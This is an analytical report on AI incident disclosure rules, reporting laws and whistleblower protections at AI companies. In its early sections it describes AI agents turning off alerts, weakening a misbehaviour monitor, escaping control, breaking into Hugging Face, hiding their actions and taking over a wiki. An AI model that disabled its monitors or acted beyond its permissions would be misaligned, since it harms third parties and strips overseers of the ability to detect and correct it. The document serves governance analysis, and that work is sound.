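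On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a system that monitors for misbehaviour and turned off some of its alerts. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company listed no outside victims and was assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation yet. Publishing at that stage fulfils the promise in the framework and is good evidence that the company will sometimes release an unflattering case before it can explain it.

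It is less clear whether OpenAI kept to its timetable, because Ghaffary gives the date of the disclosure but not of the discovery. To check the deadlines, an outsider needs to know when someone flagged each case, when reviewers chose its track and when OpenAI published it. The October case also shows a weakness in any deadline that starts when someone flags a case. An agent that turns off an alert may prevent anyone from flagging the case, so the six or 12 days never begin.

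By November, OpenAI's general account of safety, *Managing frontier AI risk*, included a section on incident response and disclosure, alongside others on containing, testing and monitoring models. Readers could judge better whether the disclosure system works if OpenAI published a running list of every flagged case, with its dates.

### What the law requires

The September framework is voluntary, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has legal force. OpenAI wrote it to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. SB 53 allows the state's attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. That is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and the publicity would probably hurt more.

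In this document OpenAI describes how staff handle possible safety incidents, which they may learn of from automated monitoring, colleagues, users, regulators or the press. Staff judge how severe the incident is, investigate it and work out whether any law requires a report. If one does, OpenAI will send the report "within the required deadlines". The part on incidents sets no deadlines of its own. It also doesn't commit the company to telling the people affected, only to considering whether other outreach is "advisable". OpenAI's precise promises are in the voluntary document rather than this enforceable one, which is more general.

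California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report a *critical safety incident*, and Arnold and Llerena note that the three laws define it identically. It has four categories:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
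- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The EU's AI Act instead uses the term *serious incident*, which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets specific deadlines.

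| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for imminent danger an authority such as the police | A yearly summary without names, from 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report by that office | 1 January 2027 |
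| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatic | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident or serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | Nothing automatic | August 2025, for companies that signed |

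The EU deadlines for a first report start when a developer learns that its model was involved in an incident. The developer must update the report until the incident is resolved, then complete it within 60 days.

New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's 15 days, but this will make little difference if few events meet the definition of a reportable incident. California also receives regular summaries of the risks that large developers find in their internal use of models, so its officials may learn about dangerous behaviour that doesn't meet that definition.

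#### Commitments by other developers

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole EU code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines. Meta declined to sign, so it has not accepted the code's fixed deadlines, but the AI Act itself still requires it to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

SB 53 also requires each large developer to publish a framework that explains how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A framework can satisfy the law without stating when the public will be told about incidents, and OpenAI's is an example. OpenAI's September deadlines go further than the law because they cover behaviour that injured nobody and commit the company to publishing a report. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants to develop more objective disclosure criteria with other developers, outside researchers,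 standards bodies and regulators. Shared criteria would make companies' reports easier to compare.

### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

Arnold and Llerena tested the state definition against the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, when much less about it was public. Nobody died or was injured, which ruled out the first three categories. So the attack didn't count as a loss of control under these laws, even though the agents had escaped OpenAI's control and broken into another company. That left only the category about deception, and an event must meet all of that category's conditions.

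The agents may have used deception against OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But Arnold and Llerena also considered a more innocent reading, in which the agents were just using every means available to solve the task. At the time, no public evidence showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The Korea Times reported in September that they had, which makes the deception condition easier to meet now than in July.

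Whether the exception for tests applies is also arguable. OpenAI was evaluating the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws inside a sealed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed the evaluation to make the models deceive OpenAI or attack a real company, so the exception probably doesn't apply. A developer's lawyer might reply that a hacking test is supposed to make models break through barriers, and that these models broke through more than anyone expected.

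The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena stress that the financial loss was limited and that the attack fell far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Most improvements in an AI model's abilities raise the risk a little, and legislators can't have meant the law to cover all of them. But the case that this attack meets the requirement is stronger than Arnold and Llerena allow, because this category requires evidence of greater risk, not of harm. Agents that find unknown flaws and break into a real company without instructions are better evidence of what a costly attack might look like than any test score.

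Uncertainty about each condition compounds. If a lawyer put the chances of meeting the three conditions at 80%, 70% and 30%, and the conditions were independent, the chance of meeting all three would be about 17%. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could concede two conditions and dispute only the third.

The definition also requires a developer to know things it may learn only by investigating. Staff can seldom tell on the first day whether an agent was deceiving them or what its behaviour implies about future catastrophes. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce this information, so the law shouldn't make it a condition of reporting. They propose that deception or loss of control should be enough to require a report, but not necessary. An unexpected event, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a failure of a developer's safeguards could also trigger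 one. The Hugging Face attack would meet all of these conditions.

A broader trigger would produce more reports, many of them trivial. This is tolerable because the state laws require little information. A report under SB 53 must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could write one in an afternoon. Arnold and Llerena suggest keeping the narrow triggers for reports that take more work, and giving an agency the power to adjust the list and to investigate when a short report isn't enough.

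They also warn about a duty to report only what a company finds in its own risk assessments. Unless the law sets a minimum standard for those assessments, the company can avoid reporting by assessing less. Polinsky and Shavell found the same problem with product tests.

### The German wiki under the EU code

The EU code more clearly covers the Hugging Face attack, because a break-in at another company is a serious cybersecurity breach on any ordinary reading. OpenAI learned of its agents' involvement on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July.

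The German wiki incident is harder to classify, as The Next Web pointed out. Anyone can edit the site, so the agents didn't have to break in. A regulator could argue that they breached OpenAI's own restrictions, but that stretches a category meant for events like cyberattacks and stolen model weights. Serious harm to property doesn't fit well either. The moderator lost many evenings deleting pages, but the takeover probably inconvenienced few other people, since the site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). If neither category applies, the code sets no deadline.

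The European Commission received a report about the wiki, so OpenAI may have thought the event was reportable, or may have reported it as a precaution. The report didn't help the site's host.

Under OpenAI's September framework, the wiki would easily count as misalignment. But the episode involved third parties and needed a complicated investigation, so it would probably have gone on the track without a deadline. Neither the code nor the framework would have set a deadline for contacting the host.

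### Confidential reports and public ones

Developers can tell a regulator things they shouldn't publish, such as a working exploit or the name of a victim. A regulator that receives reports from several companies can also notice when agents from two of them misbehave in the same way, which neither company could see alone. Developers will disclose more if they trust the recipient, so Arnold and Llerena want clear rules on confidentiality. They would also let companies combine some reports and remove identifying details, to avoid punishing companies that look for problems.

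Confidential reporting works well only if the recipient can act on the information, as NASA's analysts do in aviation. A state office without technical staff may file the report away and do nothing with it. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models, and they cite Illinois as a place where useful information could go unshared. They want states to share reports with governors, legislators and federal agencies, and they want governments to be able to warn companies that use vulnerable software.

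Public reports also attract help that a government agency could not hire. After the Hugging Face attack, academics, sceptics on social media, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors asked many of the questions that later reports answered. A confidential report to California or EU authorities would not have started that discussion.

California's yearly summary will only partly fill the gap. It leaves out names, but so few companies develop the most advanced models that if the state received two reports in a year, readers could probably guess who had sent them. Officials may therefore keep the descriptions vague. The summary may also arrive a year after other developers needed the warning.

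Neither type of report replaces contacting the party whose system the agent entered. The reporting duties in the table don't require that contact, although other laws may when an incident exposes personal data. If the EU code's five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, counted from OpenAI's written record of 12 August, officials in Brussels would have heard by 17 August, but Services Australia could still have heard nothing until 10 September.

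For most incidents, a developer can contact the victim, publish a short notice and give the regulator the full evidence confidentially. Less urgent cases can go into a periodic report. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports partly because they reduce the pressure to rush an assessment before a product launch.

Many countries have no dependable body to receive confidential reports. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to make confidentiality agreements with authorities in other countries, so the Commission could share a report with authorities in the United States or Australia, but only once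 an agreement is in place.

In the United States, developers had no general federal duty to report AI incidents when OpenAI published its framework. The Indian Express reports that the company was working on proposed ways to disclose safety, security and misalignment incidents to the federal government. Arnold and Llerena expect federal agencies to take the lead on national security, because states often lack the expertise and authority. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own. The details of any such rule will matter to people outside government, because a federal agency could receive far more information than California does and still publish none of it.

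## Raising concerns about leaders: silence, policies and disputes

Reporting laws and disclosure deadlines depend on someone inside the organisation noticing a problem and telling a person who will act. Employees find this hardest when the problem is a decision by someone senior.

### What employees don't tell their bosses

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees from industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. About 85% recalled at least one important concern that they felt unable to raise with a superior. Many of these concerns were about the competence of colleagues and bosses. People stayed quiet because they feared being punished, damaging a relationship or getting a reputation as a complainer, or because they thought speaking up would change nothing.

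A rule against retaliation doesn't help an employee who expects her boss to ignore her. She needs to see that earlier warnings led to action, so an organisation should tell staff what happened to past concerns. The study was small and counted anyone who had stayed silent even once in their career. It suggests that most people have done so at some point, but it doesn't show how often they stay silent about something dangerous.

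Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, combined interviews at a large technology company with surveys of other workers. They found that employees follow unspoken rules about speaking up, often without having tested them on their current boss:

- Don't criticise something the boss may have helped to create.
- Don't raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
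- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Expect speaking up to harm your career.

People who believed these rules more strongly reported more silence, even after the researchers accounted for other known influences. The same people reported both their beliefs and their silence, so some may have been justifying a habit they already had. But if the finding is right, even an approachable leader will miss many warnings, because staff bring these rules from earlier jobs.

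The rule about solid data is especially harmful to safety. An engineer who suspects that nobody is monitoring a test properly can't prove it without access to the monitoring records, and by the time she has proof, there may have been an accident.

### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signatories to mention that it existed, which made it a deep secret. Outsiders who noticed that former employees rarely criticised OpenAI could not tell whether those employees were content or had signed the agreement.

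Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. It removed the terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, except where they bound both sides.

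In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, while many of the risks these employees feared weren't illegal. The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and don't take away earned benefits in response to such criticism.
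2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let current and former employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when the other processes had failed, and one of them might reveal valuable information to a competitor. But a company can make such disclosures rare by granting the second request, because employees who can reach the board and an independent organisation have less reason to go to a newspaper.

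### OpenAI's policy, clause by clause

OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page one in January 2026. The newer policy covers employees, contractors, interns and anyone else who works for the company. It sorts concerns into two categories and handles each differently.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety rules | Any good-faith worry that the company's AI could cause harm |
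| First reply | Within 2 business days, as an aim | No date |
| Progress | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | Word when the review ends |
| Process | An investigation | A review that is expressly not a formal investigation |
| Who may hear of it at board level | The Audit Committee, depending on seriousness | The Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate" |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible, 30 to 45 days after the case closes | None stated |

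The choice of category matters because it determines which process applies. Suppose an employee believes that an executive skipped a required safety test to meet a launch date. If the executive broke the rules on purpose, this is misconduct. But the policy also lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, as an AI safety concern. The employee probably can't tell whether the executive acted on purpose, so she can't be sure which process will apply.

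A safety review is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The Compliance team, which runs the review, may conclude that they are and leave the decision alone. This is sensible when researchers disagree about a hard technical question, since a compliance officer is in no position to overrule them. But the review is a poor test of a reckless executive, who may have full authority and all the facts and still choose badly.

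#### Anonymity

OpenAI staff can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which lets Compliance ask follow-up questions without learning who they are. OpenAI says it can't see technical data that would identify them. Its 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The main text of the 2026 policy omits that ban, and a promise to get consent before revealing someone's identity appears only in the appendix for the European Union. OpenAI could easily restore the ban and extend the promise to everyone.

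As in the charity example, though, the details of a complaint can still give away who made it.

#### Retaliation

The policy forbids retaliation and defines it broadly to include isolating someone or cutting their responsibilities. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is reasonable because raising a concern shouldn't protect someone from bad reviews. But a manager who wanted revenge would also describe it as feedback or performance management.

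The later check for retaliation is a good idea, but it probably comes too early. A manager can wait six months and then give a poor appraisal or a small bonus. A second check after the next annual pay review would catch more of these cases.

#### Complaints about senior leaders

Before assigning a misconduct case, the company confirms that the investigators have no conflict of interest. When they finish, they take their findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. The policy doesn't specify who this manager is when the accused is the chief executive. Under the policy, the company may notify the board's Audit Committee, whereas the 2024 policy set out a process for sending some categories of concern directly to that committee. One added sentence could fix this, for example by requiring that any complaint about the chief executive or someone who reports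 to him go first to a named independent director.

#### Going outside

OpenAI's policy lets staff report to regulators, the police, Congress or California's attorney general without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to punish them for it. The list doesn't include journalists or outside safety researchers. The policy counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. These clauses are relevant to the dismissals of October 2026.

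### How the policy compares

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company insiders, had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version addressed eight of them at least partly, including three of the five most critical. It called the new version the most comprehensive policy any leading AI company had published. OpenAI told AIWI it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived.

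AIWI also found serious gaps in the policy. It includes no process for appealing the outcome, and OpenAI doesn't promise to report to the board, staff or public on how the system performs. American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, and employment contracts tend to preserve that right, so a court might not enforce the policy's promises. OpenAI may do more in practice than it has written down, but an employee deciding whether to trust the system has to judge it mainly by the written policy.

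The group advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern. It cites research in which people who had reported internally made up over 90% of the retaliation cases against companies under federal whistleblower law, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk. The figure alone doesn't support this, because most people report internally first. Suppose 950 whistleblowers report internally and 50 report externally, and employers punish 10% of the first group and 20% of the second. Internal reporters would then make up 95 of the 105 cases, or 90%, even though their risk was half that of external reporters. Seeing a lawyer first is still sound advice, because a lawyer can tell an employee which disclosures the law protects.

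According to AIWI, Anthropic was the only other leading developer that had published such a policy by January 2026; Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not. Anthropic's policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments. Its scope is narrower than OpenAI's, because an employee who thinks the commitments are too weak has no breach to report.

Anthropic dealt more directly with complaints about leaders, at least for one role. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised a way to take complaints about the officer in charge of the policy to the board. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clauses existed. This last promise addresses the worst feature of OpenAI's old exit agreements.

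The companies that published nothing may have good internal rules. But publishing a policy takes almost no effort, so under the unravelling argument, readers should assume that the unpublished rules are no better than the published ones. AIWI draws much the same conclusion.

### Legal protection for employees

California's SB 53 makes some of these voluntary promises mandatory. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer must send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and its response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

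The duty to share an employee's report with officers and directors doesn't extend to anyone the employee has accused of wrongdoing. In the charity example, this is like leaving the founder out of the board's discussion. But the law doesn't specify who should investigate the accused person, and the other officers who see the report may be that person's friends or subordinates. Sending the report only to independent directors would be safer.

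The law also shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer. An employee who sues for retaliation must show that her protected report probably contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps employees because the employer holds most of the records.

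These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who overhears an alarming conversation may have to rely on other laws. A danger also counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which has the same high threshold here as in the law's incident-reporting rules. An employee who reported that agents were filling a German wiki with messages would have trouble qualifying for protection unless she could show that the company had broken SB 53.

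AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly commit the company to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, a yearly notice of employees' rights, or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. These duties apply under SB 53 whether or not the policy mentions them, but someone who reads only the policy won't know she is entitled to monthly updates. OpenAI does exceed the law's requirements by not restricting its anonymous channel to the employees SB 53 covers.

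Federal law offers less protection. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation doesn't cover people who report only inside their company and never to the SEC. An employee who reports internally first, as most company policies encourage, can therefore lose a protection she would have had by going to the regulator.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 to fill some of the gaps. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. It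 was still pending in early November.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees e-mailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next republished its report. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could ship on time. The employees said that the company added no further security measures, and that it had dismissed or acted too slowly on similar concerns that staff had raised for months.

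OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company was committed to safety, took reports seriously and had internal channels for them. He acknowledged that the company needed to improve its security practices faster, and said it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing. In his published comments, he did not dispute that the e-mails exist.

Later evidence supports the employees on the technical point. OpenAI itself found that its product monitor would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company replayed the breach through its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. This result is weaker evidence because the people who built the new monitors probably knew what the attack looked like.

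The executives' decision is harder to judge from outside. Executives are warned about many problems, most of which may never happen, so readers would need to know what other warnings these executives received that month and what the extra monitoring would have cost. Still, the reason given in the reply that the Times describes was the release date, not that the risk was small. The release date was a reason to decide quickly, but it had no bearing on whether the tests were safe.

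OpenAI's policy might not have helped these employees. They had already told the people in charge, so a reviewer who asked whether the right people had enough information could have answered yes. The employees lacked someone with the authority to review the executives' answer and disagree with it. The board's Safety and Security Committee could have done so, but only if someone had sent it the case.

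Outsiders who reported security flaws to OpenAI had a similar experience. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. The company's head of information security called it "pretty sad" that they had gone so far to demonstrate the flaw. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Another researcher said that his report on a different flaw made no progress until he contacted friends at the company. None of these people worked for OpenAI, so retaliation can't explain the slow response. The company may just have been bad at handling unwelcome information.

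In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accused the company of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. Pusateri replied that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address it. The suit could establish more about the warnings than newspaper reporting can, because a court can order the company to produce the e-mails and order executives to explain their replies under oath.

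### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous behaviour in AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

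Balesni and Korbak had been trying to preserve people's ability to monitor AI models' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, the two worried that new designs would let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In August, Balesni and others proposed that companies agree to avoid such designs.

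On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique of this kind. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, of passing the information on. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. About a week later OpenAI dismissed the researchers in simultaneous meetings.

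The three say they never received a written explanation. Their accounts of the reasons they heard, and their answers, come from Hindustan Times, their posts in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), and Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter to OpenAI's safety bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

| | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
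|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's e-mail | She had asked the company to remove her access, opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

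All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also deny leaking to The Information, and point out that the article harmed their own effort to get companies to agree. Greenblatt also denies being the source. Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual", and Korbak believes he lost his job for raising concerns about monitoring.

OpenAI rejects this. In a 9 October statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter described and the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns. They added that the company forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for speaking up. They agreed with the letter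 that the whole industry must commit to keeping models monitorable.

The company later told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the mailbox itself, so it is unclear what the company did object to.

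#### Weighing the two accounts

Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Its January policy already listed using unapproved communication channels and unauthorised disclosure as misconduct, so it didn't invent these offences in September. Many of its staff also hold views like Wang's. According to the researchers' own letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development, and there is no sign that the company dismissed them in large numbers. However, a company that wanted to frighten its staff might dismiss only the most prominent critics.

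The lack of a written charge favours the researchers. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is a good reason not to tell the public why someone lost her job, but doesn't justify keeping the details from her. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three if it had specific concerns. But OpenAI may fear that a written charge would reveal how it traces leaks or help the researchers in a lawsuit, and an honest company could have the same fears.

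The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. They could have hidden one, but Korbak says that security-minded people across Silicon Valley routinely use the setting. Suppose that 80% of leakers and 60% of innocent people in the same job would use it. An investigator who initially thought there was a 30% chance that someone had leaked should raise that estimate only to about 36% after finding the setting switched on. Because the messages were deleted, the researchers also can't use them to show that they shared nothing secret.

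The explanation may also lie somewhere between a serious leak and a deliberate pretext. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni saying part of him hopes it was "just a badly executed investigation", carried out by tired and paranoid people after a difficult summer. If the rules were unclear about private messages to an outside auditor, the researchers and the investigators may both have believed they were following them.

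Whatever the motive, the dismissals may discourage other staff. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but OpenAI could check his claim by surveying its staff anonymously and comparing use of the Integrity Line before and after October. It could also publish rules on how staff may talk to outside evaluators, which the three asked for in their letter.

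#### Earlier dismissals and later developments

OpenAI had faced similar disputes before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections, as Sayidali and colleagues recount.

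These cases are weak evidence of a pattern. Safety staff raise concerns as part of their work, so almost any of them who lose their jobs will have raised one recently. The press also rarely covers dismissals that nobody disputes.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, including Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. Constantin reports that they wanted answers by 13 November and also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who had raised concerns or spoken to safety groups. The letter carries some political weight but can't compel OpenAI to answer.

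On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a condition that Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so the public would at least know that OpenAI was withholding something. The three dismissed researchers object that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants.

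### The lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer, joined Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) summarises his complaint, in which he says he repeatedly warned that xAI was neglecting the safety of its chatbot, Grok, and that this would lead it to break the law. According to Kim, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, flouted Musk's instructions. Kim says that Ba abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to brief the company's leaders on AI safety.

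When Kim filed his complaint, neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, so the public had only his account. The complaint contains allegations, and Kim chose which details to include. The timing he describes suggests a link between his dismissal and the presentation, but xAI might have planned the dismissal weeks before anyone scheduled the presentation. Dated messages could show which came first, and a court can order xAI to produce them. If the two sides settle before a trial, the messages may stay private.

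If Kim's account is accurate, the chief executive wanted the warnings and a manager in between stopped them. This is easier to fix than a problem with the chief executive himself. A regular meeting between safety staff and the board would solve much of it, especially if managers had to give the board a reason for cancelling the meeting or removing a speaker.

### What record would settle a dispute

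Outsiders can't resolve these cases because the same visible facts fit an honest employer and a dishonest one. With either, an employee raises a concern, the company says it dismissed her for something else, and it withholds the details as confidential. Lawyers would probably advise an innocent company to say as little as a guilty one.

An organisation could make a later check possible by keeping five things on file:

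- The concern itself, with its date, the names of the people who received it and their written answer.
- The rule that the employee is supposed to have broken, and the date when staff first had it in writing.
- The specific conduct, the evidence for it and the employee's reply, all dated before the decision.
- The name of whoever first proposed the dismissal, the date, and whether the employee had ever complained about that person.
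- What happened to other people who broke the same rule.

The last item is often the most informative. Suppose that 30 employees used private messages to talk to outside researchers, ten of them had criticised the company's safety practices, and the company dismissed three of those critics. If it had picked three of the 30 at random, the chance that all three would be critics is only about 3%. But if 25 of the 30 had been critics, the chance would be about 57%, and the dismissals would be little evidence that the company had targeted critics. The comparison also assumes that all 30 did similar things. If the three had sent design secrets and the others had only arranged lunch, the company would have had a good reason to treat them differently.

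This file can stay confidential. A retired judge or another outsider whom both sides accept could read it, hear the employee, and report only whether a written rule existed, whether she broke it, and whether the company treated her like others who broke it. The company's methods for tracing leaks and the employee's messages could both stay private. This works only if staff write the documents at the time, because after the dismissal the company can choose the reasons that look best.

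## Norms for organisations that nobody outside supervises

Leaders who break a voluntary norm can rewrite or cancel it, whereas a chief executive who breaks a reporting law risks a fine. For example, an organisation might agree to let a retired judge read its dismissal files, but the judge still depends on the organisation to hand them over, and its leaders can cancel the arrangement when it embarrasses them.

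No arrangement can fully prevent a leader who answers to nobody from suspending a norm. Some give the leader something to lose by doing so, or at least make the suspension visible to people who can resign, stop giving money or warn others. To compare arrangements, it helps to ask how a leader would switch each one off and who would notice without being told.

| Arrangement | How a leader could suspend it | Who would notice |
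|---|---|---|
| An incident log open to all staff | Restrict access, or discourage entries | All staff in the first case, few in the second |
| Blameless written reviews | Skip one | Staff who handled the incident |
| Publication dates fixed in advance | Miss the date | Anyone who knows the date |
| Written reasons for every exception | Withhold something without giving a reason | Almost nobody, unless someone else keeps the list |
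| Recusal of the person concerned | Stay in the room | The others in the room |
| A named outside recipient for concerns | Dismiss the recipient | The recipient |
| No non-disparagement terms | Put them in the next exit agreement | The person leaving, who may have to sign away the right to mention it |
| Regular counts of reports | Stop counting, or change the definitions | Readers in the first case, few in the second |

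Fixed dates and outside recipients do best here, because the leader has no authority over the people who would notice.

### Records, dates and counts

In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted the wrong database, and the company let the public read its working notes while staff tried to recover the data. Few organisations need a log that open, and one that all staff can read is usually enough. But people write less when their boss can read the log, and they are more likely to record a crashed server than an order to ignore it.

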